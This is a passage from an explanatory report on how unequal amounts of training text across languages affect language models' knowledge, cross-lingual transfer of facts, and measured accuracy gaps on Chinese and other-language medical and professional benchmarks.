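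All three studies are experiments in which the researchers chose the training text and measured the results. They give strong evidence that more text in a language makes a model better at predicting that language, but weaker evidence about medical answers, because none of the models had more than about 8 billion parameters and a lower loss does not guarantee more knowledge. Cao and colleagues did find that lower loss went with higher accuracy on common-sense tasks in six languages, none of them Chinese. On CMMLU, a test of general knowledge in Chinese, a model trained on the mixture that Guo and colleagues had optimised scored 33.7%, slightly below the 34.8% of a model trained on equal shares of 16 languages.

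### Do languages compete for space in a model?

A model stores what it learns from every language in the same parameters, so each new language may leave less room for the others. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. To measure it, Longpre and colleagues trained models on 4 to 50 languages in equal amounts and added the number of languages, *K*, to the scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A* × *K*^φ/*N*^α + *B* × *K*^ψ/*D*^β,

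where *D* is the text in the language being measured. They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. If the number of languages rises from 4 to 50 while the model's size and the text per language stay the same, the parameter term grows by about 32%. The text term shrinks by about 10%, because the languages also help one another.

A somewhat larger model can make up for the crowding. In a summary of the study for Google Research, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) say that a developer who doubles the number of languages needs 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much text in total, which is 17% less text per language.

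Many of the largest current models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which reduces competition between languages. Each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so the model can store more without doing more computation per token. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Dag, Srivastava and colleagues expanded the training text from 12 languages to 200 while keeping the text in each of the original 12 constant. The loss in those 12 rose by 0.080 in ordinary models but by only 0.014 in models with 32 experts. The models were small, with at most 590 million parameters active for any token.

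These numbers are not strictly comparable with the losses in the table for Chinese, because the two studies used different text and adjusted the loss differently. Still, adding 188 languages increased the loss by only 0.08, while a tenfold difference in the amount of Chinese text can change it by 0.47. For a language as large as Chinese in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, a shortage of text is probably a bigger problem than competition from other languages.

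However, the average can recover while some languages remain worse off. Dag and colleagues also expanded a mixture from 50 languages to 200. They calculated that returning the average loss of the original 50 to its old level would take 1.92 times as much computation, but 32 of the 50 would still be worse off than before. Restoring all 50 would take 2.32 times as much.

### How tokenizers cut Chinese medical terms

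A tokenizer built from text with little Chinese has few tokens for Chinese words or characters. Only several hundred of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's tokenizer are Chinese characters, and it splits any other Chinese character into three tokens, one for each byte. The word for epilepsy, 癫痫, has two such characters, so it becomes six tokens. A tokenizer with a token for each character would need two, and one with a token for the whole word would need one.

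Llama 2's 2.6 billion Chinese tokens therefore contain less writing than the same number of English tokens would. Splitting words into more pieces also makes a question slower and more expensive to process, and means less text fits within the model's input limit.

There is less evidence about accuracy. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search program can compare it with others. Each test item has a sentence in some language, its English counterpart and an altered English version, for example one with "not" added. The model passes if it rates the sentence as more similar to the true counterpart than to the altered version. Across three sets of 61 to 275 languages, models tended to score lower in languages whose text the tokenizer splits into more pieces. The rank correlations were between −0.52 and −0.79,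 where −1 would mean the two rankings are exactly reversed.

This evidence is only correlational. Languages with more training text had higher scores, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.77 on two of the sets, but these languages also tend to have better tokenizers, so either factor could explain the higher scores. The evidence also comes from embedding models, which do not write answers.

In ATLAS, Longpre and colleagues trained Chinese-only models with a tokenizer built from Chinese text and with one built for hundreds of languages. For a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 125 billion tokens, their equations give a loss of 1.52 with the Chinese tokenizer and 1.57 with the shared one. With 12.5 billion tokens, there is practically no difference. The effect seems small, but the shared tokenizer was designed to cover nearly every character, so the result is weak evidence about a tokenizer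 that covers Chinese as poorly as Llama 2's. The result is also for ordinary web text, and medical terms contain more rare characters.

### Why rare facts suffer most

Loss is an average over all tokens, and only a few of them depend on any particular fact. A model can therefore predict Chinese text very well and still get the dose in a Chinese guideline wrong. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same documents 100 times. The model's predictions of the text improved and then levelled off, but its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

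The best-known evidence on rare facts comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took questions from a quiz collection and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

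Documents about a fact help a model learn it. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those that had few. Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder for some other reason, since people did best on the rarest facts in a second set of questions. The document counts are rough, because in a sample that the researchers checked by hand, only 33% of the matching documents contained enough information to answer the question.

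A shortage of text does most damage to rare facts, because models recall a fact better when more training documents mention it. Suppose that one medical fact appears once in every 100,000 Chinese tokens and another once in every billion. Llama 2's 2.6 billion Chinese tokens would contain the common fact 26,000 times and the rare one two or three times. Llama 3.1's estimated 0.4 trillion Chinese tokens would contain the rare fact about 400 times. Both models could easily learn the common fact, but only Llama 3.1 would have much chance of learning the rare one. These frequencies are invented, but a detail from a Chinese guideline is likely to be far rarer than a fact that every textbook repeats.

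More recent work confirms the basic pattern in newer models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked almost 9,000 of them against databases. For 16 of the models, they fitted the equation

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ),

where quality is the accuracy of the references on a scale from 0 to 1, *P* is the number of parameters and *S* is the number of published works on the topic. The constants α, β and γ come from the fit, and the function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Model size and topic size together explained 60% of the variation. In the middle of the scale, ten times as many published works went with a score about 0.08 higher. Within the Llama family, ten times as many parameters went with a score about 0.22 higher. This evidence is correlational, and the number of published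 works is only a stand-in for the number of documents in the training text.

Other studies suggest that factors besides the number of documents matter. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a one-billion-parameter model through training and found that a fact's frequency did not by itself determine whether the model learned or forgot it. The timing of the fact's first appearance may also matter. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews experiments in which models trained on controlled sets of facts could answer questions about a fact only if the training text stated it in several wordings. A model may therefore learn less from a hundred websites that copy the same guideline paragraph than from a few articles that explain it in their own words.

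Researchers also disagree about why models get rare facts wrong. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, which suggests that models lack the capacity to store them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared the most popular fifth of facts with the least popular fifth and found that models had stored nearly as many of the rare facts (a gap of about five points), but were much worse at recalling the ones they had stored when they answered without reasoning first. If this also holds for Chinese medicine, a wrong answer about a guideline does not prove that the guideline was missing from the training text, and letting the model reason before it answers might help more than adding text.

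Kandpal and colleagues counted only English documents. Many facts that matter to a Chinese doctor appear in both English and Chinese, but the English documents count towards a Chinese answer only if the model can recall in Chinese what it learned in English.

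## Can a model use in one language what it learned in another?

Suppose a model's training text contains 10,000 English documents about a drug interaction and only 10 Chinese ones. If everything the model learns in English is also available in Chinese, a doctor who asks in Chinese benefits from all 10,010 documents. If nothing carries over, the doctor benefits only from the 10 Chinese ones. In the quiz results for BLOOM, a difference of that size in the number of relevant documents went with more than twice the accuracy.

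Cross-lingual transfer is a model's use in one language of what it learned from text in another. Without any transfer, a model would have to learn every fact separately in each language. Perfect transfer would make a fact that the model read only in English available in Chinese, so language imbalance would matter mainly for facts that nobody writes down in English. The transfer scores in ATLAS don't show which of these cases is closer to the truth, because they measure how well a model predicts Chinese text, not whether it can state a given fact in Chinese.

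### Facts from one language's Wikipedia

Transfer is hard to measure because well-known facts appear in many languages. A model that can name the capital of France in Chinese may have learned it from Chinese text. *ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) therefore used articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia, which included Chinese. For example, only the German Wikipedia had an article about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. Google's Gemini wrote a question from the opening of each article. Human annotators removed questions about general knowledge, added missing context and checked the translations. This left 384 questions, each in 12 languages, which a model has to answer without any documents.

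The test, ECLeKTic, has two scores. The overall score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly both in the article's language and in the other language tested. The transfer score is the same percentage, but counts only questions the model answers correctly in the article's language. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions from German articles correctly in German, and 39 of those also in Chinese, its overall score is 39% and its transfer score is 65%.

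In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall score, 41.6%, and GPT-4o had the best transfer score, 67.0%. Later that year, *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reported overall scores of 51.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 23.7% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The newest results are in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models. The table shows results for some of them, in per cent, with an adjusted score that the researchers devised.

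| | Correct in other languages | Transfer score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.5 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 29.4 | 44.9 | 60.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 | 48.9 | 65.9 |

The adjustment corrects a flaw in the transfer score. Suppose a model gets every question right half the time, in any language. Its transfer score is only 50%, even though the language of the question makes no difference. If its success rate then rises in every language, the transfer score rises too, although transfer was already perfect. Bajpai and colleagues ask each question ten times in each language and fit a straight line that predicts the success rate in other languages from the rate in the original one. An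 adjusted score of 85 means that a question with a success rate of 80% in the original language has a rate of about 68% in the others.

On this measure, Gemini 3 Flash scores only 3 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 12 points higher on the transfer score. Bajpai and colleagues conclude that progress on ECLeKTic has stalled, which is a little too strong. In one of their checks, the median adjusted score was 65 for models whose training data ended before 2025 and 75 for models with later data.

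Reasoning before answering makes a larger difference. With reasoning turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash's adjusted score fell by 21 points. About 96% of its reasoning text was in English, even when the question was not. However, the researchers never saw it translate a whole question first.

Transfer is also weaker between languages with different scripts. Averaged over all 20 models, the adjusted score was 79 for languages that shared a script and 62 for those that did not. Sharing a script seems to matter more than being related. Indonesian is unrelated to the European languages but uses the same alphabet, and in the test by Goldman and colleagues, facts transferred between it and those languages about as well as they did among the European languages themselves. Of the other 11 languages, only Japanese shares characters with Chinese.

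### Removing facts from the training text

ECLeKTic assumes that a fact with no Wikipedia article in a language is also rare in the rest of that language's training text, which nobody can check for closed models. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed facts from the training text directly. They further trained a small English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixing in some English so that the model would not forget what it had learned in English. They chose 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton, and trained separate versions of the model on altered Persian text.

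For each fact, the model had to pick the correct sentence from five Persian sentences that differed only in the answer, such as the place where Einstein died, and the wrong answers were plausible. The transfer score again counts only facts that the model gets right in English.

| Persian training text | Text removed | Correct in Persian | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | – | 26.0% | 27.5% |
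| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| Without sentences naming both Einstein and Princeton | 0.6% | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| Without any sentence naming Einstein | 8.5% | 32.4% | 39.9% |
| With neutral sentences in place of those naming Einstein | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.6% |
| Without random other sentences | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.6% |

The control, in the last row, lost nearly as much text as the version without Einstein but kept every sentence about the 500 facts, and its accuracy did not fall. The drop from 46.6% to 32.4% therefore comes from the missing facts, not the smaller amount of text. Removing only the sentences that contain both names was not enough to cause this drop, probably because the model could still connect Einstein and Princeton across neighbouring sentences.

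The key result is the transfer score of 39.9% for the version that never saw the names in Persian. Random guessing would give 20%, but the English model reached 27.5% without any Persian training. Transfer therefore added about 12 points over the English model, and the model still got six in ten of the facts it knew in English wrong in Persian, so Oji and colleagues call transfer limited.

Transfer also depended on how well the English text covered a fact. The score was close to the floor for people and places that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text, and about 50% for those that appeared a million times or more. It was 41.5% for internationally known subjects and 25.0% for Persian ones. The model got only about 24 of the 114 Persian facts right in English, so the 25.0% represents just six facts and is very uncertain.

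The experiment gives the clearest evidence of how much transfer there is, but only for one small model and one pair of languages with different scripts. It is also a harsher test than most real cases, because Chinese training text will mention any common drug many times, even if it lacks a particular fact about it. The version with neutral sentences is closer to that situation, and its results were even worse, but its artificial, repetitive sentences may have harmed the model.

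### Questions about particular countries

*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models in 13 languages with about 800 questions on which country a city, artist, festival or politician belongs to. In English, Chinese, French and Japanese, the models got 3.8% of questions about the language's own country wrong, and 29.8% of questions about other countries. In five languages with less text, including Nepali and Swahili, the error rates were 29.5% and 53.9%. The best model, Llama-3-70B, had error rates of 2.4% and 9.9% over all 13 languages.

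These figures probably exaggerate the problem. A model that always answers "Saudi Arabia" to questions in Arabic would get every home-country question right without knowing anything. Some individual mistakes are still instructive. Llama-3-70B correctly placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but in Hindi it confused the name with Rio de Janeiro and answered Brazil.

Transfer from Chinese into English also matters for Chinese medical questions, because Chinese guidelines may be available only in Chinese. *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual* (Kang and Kim, 2025) used Google's translation service to translate factual questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests into English. On the 1,060 Chinese questions, all four models scored 5 to 10 points lower in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite fell from 71.7% to 61.2%. The Korean results were similar, but two of the four models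 did better on the Arabic questions in English.

When Kang and Kim told the models to think in Chinese and answer in English, scores on the translated Chinese questions rose by 0.3 to 3.2 points. This suggests the models had some of the missing facts, but the gains are small, and the instruction may not have changed the language they processed the questions in. Translation errors could also account for much of the original drop in scores.

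### What happens inside the model?

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context, and a final step turns the numbers into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can apply that final step to the numbers from a middle layer to see which words the model would predict if it stopped there.

*When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises the three-stage account that researchers have drawn from such work. The early layers convert the input language into a representation of concepts shared across languages, the middle layers work with those concepts, and the late layers convert the result into the output language. The best evidence comes from experiments that copy numbers from one run of a model into another. If the numbers for "lung" from a French prompt make the model produce the Chinese word for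 lung, they must represent the concept and not just the French word.

In models trained mostly on English, the shared representation leans towards English. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) notes that the middle layers often yield English words even when the prompt is in another language. But English does not seem to be necessary for sharing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a study in which a shared representation also formed in models whose training text was not mainly English.

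Even if the concepts are shared, a fact learned in English can fail to reach a Chinese answer because of an error at either end of this process. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found both kinds of failure. Sometimes a question in another language did not sufficiently activate the mechanism that recalls facts in English, and sometimes the model found the English answer but translated it wrongly. Correcting the model's internal numbers at these two points raised recall by more than 35% in the worst-performing language. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) also traced many errors to the late conversion into the output language, and found that a shortcut around the final layers made answers more accurate and more consistent.

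Training can somewhat improve a model's ability to use in one language what it learned in another. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for answering the same multiple-choice question correctly in 12 languages, with a bonus if all 12 answers were right. They then tested it on different facts, without answer options. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points in the training languages and by 8.2 points in ten others. The training had not included those facts, so the model must have learned many of them earlier, although it may also have become better at giving answers in the expected form.

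### Is the fact absent, or stored but not reached?

When a model gives a wrong answer in Chinese, it may not have stored the relevant fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it when asked in Chinese. Rewording the question, adding a hint or having the model reason may be enough to bring out a stored fact, but a missing one has to come from more training text or from a document supplied with the question. Several tests help distinguish the two cases.

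| Test | If the fact is absent | If the fact is stored but not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in the language where the fact is best known | Still wrong | Right |
| Ask many times | Guesses unrelated to the right answer | Answers that centre on the right one |
| Leave names in their original language | No improvement | Often right |
| Name the language or topic of the source | No improvement | Often right |

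*LiveCLKTBench* (2025) uses the first test. A model that answers correctly in the original language but wrongly in the other has failed to transfer the fact, while a model that answers wrongly in both counts as never having learned it. Whether the model never learned the fact is less certain, because models sometimes store rare facts that they cannot recall in any language without reasoning.

Piratla and colleagues asked models the same questions repeatedly in different languages. In Hindi, Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably gave the correct founding year, 1992, for Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation. Its answers in other languages varied widely but centred on roughly the same year, which would be unlikely if the model lacked the fact. Across five models, the average answer in the other languages matched the average answer in the original language for about 90% of ECLeKTic questions. This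 method may overstate transfer, because it combines the answers from all 11 other languages and could miss a failure in just one of them. It also provides little evidence about languages with very little training text. Still, the result is good evidence that large models often have the fact but give it less consistently in another language.

Names cause much of the difficulty. When Piratla and colleagues left the names in a translated question in their original language, two Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy they had lost. Goldman and colleagues found that hints also helped. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 34.5% overall without help, 41.4% when told which language the fact came from, and 47.4% when also given the title of the original article. A general reminder to use knowledge from other languages made almost no difference.

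With the original article in the prompt, the score rose to 94.3%. The model could therefore read one language and answer in another, and its main problem was recall. This test cannot show whether the model had stored the fact, because the article supplies it. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Where's Waldo?*, using facts too recent for the models to have learned. They gave each model two documents, only one of which contained the answer. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did about as well whether or not the question was in that document's language. Three models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 points better when the languages matched. When the two documents contradicted each other, models tended to follow the one in the question's language. A model given both a Chinese and an American guideline might therefore recommend different treatments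 when asked in Chinese and in English.

### How far does this apply to medicine?

These tests mostly use facts that are obscure outside one country, and ECLeKTic's annotators removed questions about science. But much of medicine is the same everywhere and is taught in many languages. Textbooks in every major language explain how ultraviolet light damages DNA, for example, so a model can learn this from Chinese text and needs little transfer from other languages.

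Conceptual knowledge also seems to transfer better. Bajpai and colleagues ran the same 20 models on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a translated test of academic knowledge and reasoning (for example, the term for a person with cells from two different fertilised eggs). The adjusted score was about the same for languages that share the English alphabet (79) and those that do not (81), whereas on ECLeKTic scores were 17 points lower for languages in a different script. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better in the other 28 languages than in English, though Claude Opus 4.7 did about 6 points worse. A model that understands heart failure in English can therefore probably reason about it in Chinese.

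Names are more likely to cause trouble. The Chinese name for metformin, a common diabetes drug, is 二甲双胍, which describes its chemical structure and looks and sounds nothing like the English name. A model has to learn that the two names refer to the same drug before it can use English facts about metformin in a Chinese answer. Metformin is common enough that a model has many chances to learn this from Chinese text. New drugs, rare diseases and the names of clinical trials appear much less often in Chinese, so transfer probably fails most for them. None of these studies measured transfer for medical names.

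Transfer also cannot supply facts that the model never learned in any language. The results for Persian subjects suggest that English text may do little to help a model answer questions about China's own guidelines and statistics. The model would have to learn most of those from Chinese text, and answering questions about them in English would then depend on transfer from Chinese to English.

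## How large is the gap on professional questions across languages?

On professional questions translated from English, the strongest models typically score one to five points lower in Chinese than in English. Weaker models can lose ten points or more, and the loss is much greater in lower-resource languages such as Zulu. On questions from a country's own examinations, the strongest models can do better in the original language than in English.

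### Broad tests translated from English

*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same 11,829 questions in 29 languages. The questions cover 14 disciplines, including law, and have ten answer options. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated them from English, then reviewed and revised its own drafts. A second model then checked for serious errors, and professional translators rated a sample in 15 of the languages. The Chinese sample averaged 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

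| | English | Chinese | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 75.5 | 71.9 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.6 | 73.9 | 63.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 80.7 | 77.4 | 70.8 | 46.4 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 66.5 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.7 | 58.4 | 49.0 | 33.6 |

The 15 models in the main comparison scored a median of 4.8 points lower in Chinese than in English. Four of the models in the table scored about 80% in English but between 46% and 67% in Zulu, so a model's English score is a poor predictor of its score in a lower-resource language.

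Unlike DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers. The two models score almost the same in English, but R1 scores 4 points higher in Chinese and 14 points higher in Zulu. In Qwen3-235B, however, reasoning raised the English and Chinese scores by about 7 points each, which left the gap between them about the same.

Some of the scores probably reflect formatting failures. InternLM3-8B, a small Chinese model, scored 0.0% in Czech, although guessing would give 10%, so it must have failed to return usable answers. GPT-4o's lower score in English (59.9%) than in German (69.6%) may have a similar cause. A surprising gap between languages for a single model on this test is therefore weak evidence about its knowledge.

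A test translated from English also keeps the subject matter of the original. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in MMLU, an older, widely used test with 57 subjects, which they released in 42 languages. They asked 200 annotators to review 2,850 of the English questions. By majority vote, 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Of the questions about Western culture, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States.

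A model could do well on such questions in Chinese because it has learned a lot about America. This problem is much smaller in medicine, where annotators marked only 19 of 350 questions (about 5%) as culturally sensitive, compared with 68% of humanities questions. A translated medical test therefore mostly measures knowledge that is useful everywhere, rather than knowledge of Chinese practice.

Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on the culturally sensitive questions and on the remaining questions, and compared each ranking with the one for the full set of annotated questions. An average of 5.7 models per language changed places on the culturally sensitive questions, compared with 3.4 on the rest. Chinese and Hindi were the most affected. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of culture, because the remaining questions make up 72% of the full set, so their ranking is bound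 to be similar.

### Examinations from each country

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) covers local knowledge by drawing 197,243 questions in 44 languages from school, university and professional exams, including medical and legal licensing exams. About 19% of the questions concern local laws, regulations or procedures, a category that includes clinical guidelines. GPT-4o answered 77.3% of a balanced sample correctly. Reasoning step by step raised this to 79.0%, with some of the largest gains on professional exams. But each language has its own questions, so a lower score in one could simply mean that its exams are harder.

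The second version of the test, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), solves this problem by adding an English translation of every question. It contains more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, translated by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge they require, and its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. The table compares GPT-5.5 with an open model from Alibaba. Figures are percentages averaged over all languages.

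| Knowledge required | GPT-5.5, original language | GPT-5.5, English | Qwen3-32B, original language | Qwen3-32B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere, such as biochemistry | 78.7 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 71.6 |
| Different in each country, such as prescription rules | 76.2 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
| Widely documented facts about a place | 86.1 | 82.5 | 62.7 | 72.6 |
| Facts recorded mainly in local sources | 72.5 | 63.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

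Qwen3-32B scored higher in English on every kind of question, as expected of a model that handles many of the 91 languages poorly. GPT-5.5 and the other three leading models in the comparison scored higher overall in the original language. For GPT-5.5, the advantage of the original language over English was largest on facts recorded mainly in local sources.

This advantage has several possible causes. A model may recall a local fact more easily in the language in which it learned it. Translation can also remove useful information. A question in Greek about a speed limit implies that the country is Greece or Cyprus, but the same question in English may not indicate the country. Ordinary translation errors and leaked exam questions would also favour the original language, and may explain why GPT-5.5 does slightly better in it even on questions whose answers are the same everywhere.

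Questions about local facts were hard for all the models. The four leading models scored 14.5 points lower on them than on questions about widely documented facts about a place, even in the original language. Poor handling of the language probably doesn't explain most of that drop, because the same models did well on other questions in the same languages.

### Medical questions in twelve languages

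For medicine, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, built GlobMed, a collection of more than 800,000 items in 20 languages. Their translation system works in steps:

1. A program finds the medical terms in an item and looks them up in a dictionary of about 350,000 translation pairs.
2. A language model drafts a translation, using the dictionary entries.
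3. An agent, here a language model with a fixed role, reviews the draft and suggests changes.
4. Another agent writes the final version.

The dictionary covers Chinese and seven other major languages, but none of the African ones. Medical experts then rated samples of the translations.

Yang and colleagues used part of the collection, GlobMed-Bench, to test 56 models in 12 languages, including Chinese. Each model answered 9,670 items per language, five times each. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy at 77.3%, and OpenAI's o4-mini was second at 77.2%. The best open model, gpt-oss-120B, reached 74.7%, and the weakest scored about 15%. Nearly all the models did significantly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, and Chinese models did particularly well in Chinese. In an additional test with 30 free-text health questions in six languages, two of the stronger models also showed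 gaps between languages.

The gap between major languages depended on where the questions came from. On questions originally in English, scores in most other languages were significantly lower than in English. On questions from Spanish medical examinations, scores in the major languages differed much less from those in Spanish. This fits the idea that translation defects make a model look worse in every language but the original.

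But there are two other explanations. Models are generally weaker in Spanish than in English, so other languages can match Spanish more easily. The English comparison also used four sets of questions and the Spanish one used two, which makes a significant result more likely for English. In addition, the statistical tests compared repeated runs on the same questions, so a significant result shows that a gap reappears when the model answers those questions again, but it is weaker evidence of a gap on new ones.

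*Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, compared how models performed in German, French and Italian. It used 114 practice questions for the Swiss medical licensing examination, which professional medical translators had put into the three languages. The official site does not publish the answer key, so the answers are less likely to have leaked into training data than those of most tests. Five models from 2024 and early 2025 scored between 64% and 87%, all above a typical pass mark of 60%.

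Accuracy did not differ significantly between French and German, but it was lower in Italian, with an odds ratio of 0.64 relative to German. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly in German would answer about 72% correctly in Italian. But Italian is not generally a weak language for these models. On MMLU-ProX, Llama 3.3-70B did better in Italian than in German or French. The lower Italian accuracy may therefore be due more to these particular questions and translations than to the amount of Italian training text.

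Models also generally did better on non-English questions when the instructions were in English, but the language of the instructions made little difference for the two best models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Formatting could again explain part of the advantage of English instructions, because Strasser and colleagues limited replies to ten tokens, and a model that began with a phrase instead of a letter could be cut off before it answered.

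They also asked the two best models to explain their wrong answers. Most of Claude's were reasoning errors in which the stated facts were correct. One error depended on local practice. A two-year-old had just recovered from a seizure with fever, and the expected answer was to see the child at the doctor's practice the same day. Claude recommended an emergency centre, which might be the right advice in a country where same-day appointments are hard to get.

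### Why the average misdescribes the strongest models

*HealMed*, the nine-language test that 23 physicians and other medical experts helped to build and review, gives the most detailed recent figures for medicine. Of its 1,000 items per language, 600 have fixed answers. These are 300 multiple-choice questions and 300 inference items, which involve, for example, deciding whether one clinical statement follows from another or contradicts it.

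On these 600 items, 14 models scored an average of 6.5 points lower in Chinese than in English, 15.4 lower in Swahili and 28.9 lower in Zulu. The gap for Thai, which has much less digital text than Chinese, was only 5.9 points. Because these averages combine very different models, the table separates the five closed models, whose parameters are not public, from the nine open ones. The figures come from the published scores, with equal weight for each of the six source datasets.

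| | English score (%) | Loss in Chinese (points) | Loss in Swahili (points) | Loss in Zulu (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 models | 79.4 | 6.5 | 15.4 | 28.9 |
| Five closed models | 87.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| Nine open models | 75.1 | 8.0 | 21.9 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 84.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | 77.4 | 2.2 | 18.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (open) | 77.0 | 5.6 | 31.7 | 51.3 |
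| Llama 3.3-70B (open) | 78.6 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 42.1 |
| MediPhi (open) | 65.7 | 21.6 | 35.7 | 39.1 |

The closed models lost no more in Swahili than in Chinese. The 14-model average fell 15 points in Swahili, which greatly overstates the loss for a leading model. *HealMed* also compares the average over six higher-resource languages, including Chinese, with the average over Thai, Swahili and Zulu. For the closed models, the two averages differed by 1.9 to 5.5 points.

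Even in Chinese, a few weak models raise the average loss considerably. MediPhi, a medical model with 3.8 billion parameters, lost 21.6 points, and without it the average loss would be 5.3 points. The median loss was 4.6 points. DeepSeek-V3 had the smallest loss in Chinese of all 14 models but lost almost 30 points in Zulu, probably because its developer trained it on a lot of Chinese text and very little Zulu.

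The figures for single models are imprecise. If a model's English and Chinese results differ on about a tenth of the 600 items, the margin of error for its gap is close to three points, so GPT-5.4's loss of 2.4 points in Chinese could be due to chance. But all five closed models scored lower in Chinese, so a small loss for the group is probably real.

The loss also depends on the task. On the three sets of medical exam questions, the closed models scored only 1.6 to 2.9 points lower in Chinese than in English. Their English scores were above 90%, so a ceiling effect may hide part of the gap. They lost 6.5 points on MedNLI, a set of inference questions based on American hospital notes. Small differences in wording can change the answers to these questions, so the results are sensitive to both the model's Chinese and the translation.

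### How much does expert revision change the scores?

*HealMed* tested the same models on the original machine translations. After correction for a slight change in English, scores on the two versions differed by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, and by less in the other languages. These averages ignore whether scores rose or fell, so random variation between runs also increases them.

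In Chinese, expert revision of the machine translations had its clearest effect on MedNLI, raising scores by 3.4 points. Without it, the 14 models' average loss on that set would have been about 12 points instead of 9. That difference is nearly as large as the closed models' average loss in Chinese. Yet experts had rated the Chinese machine translations 4.73 out of 5 for accuracy and changed only about 5% of the words. Translation can therefore have a sizable effect on the measured gap even when a translated test has a good average rating.

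For the 400 free-text questions, GPT-5.5 graded the answers of ten models from 1 to 5. Compared with English, the average score fell by 0.09 to 0.27 points in Chinese and the four other higher-resource languages, by 0.94 in Swahili and by 1.26 in Zulu. About half of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terminology. The two closed models still scored well outside English. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.57 in Chinese and 4.10 in English, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 4.00 in Chinese and 4.31 in English.

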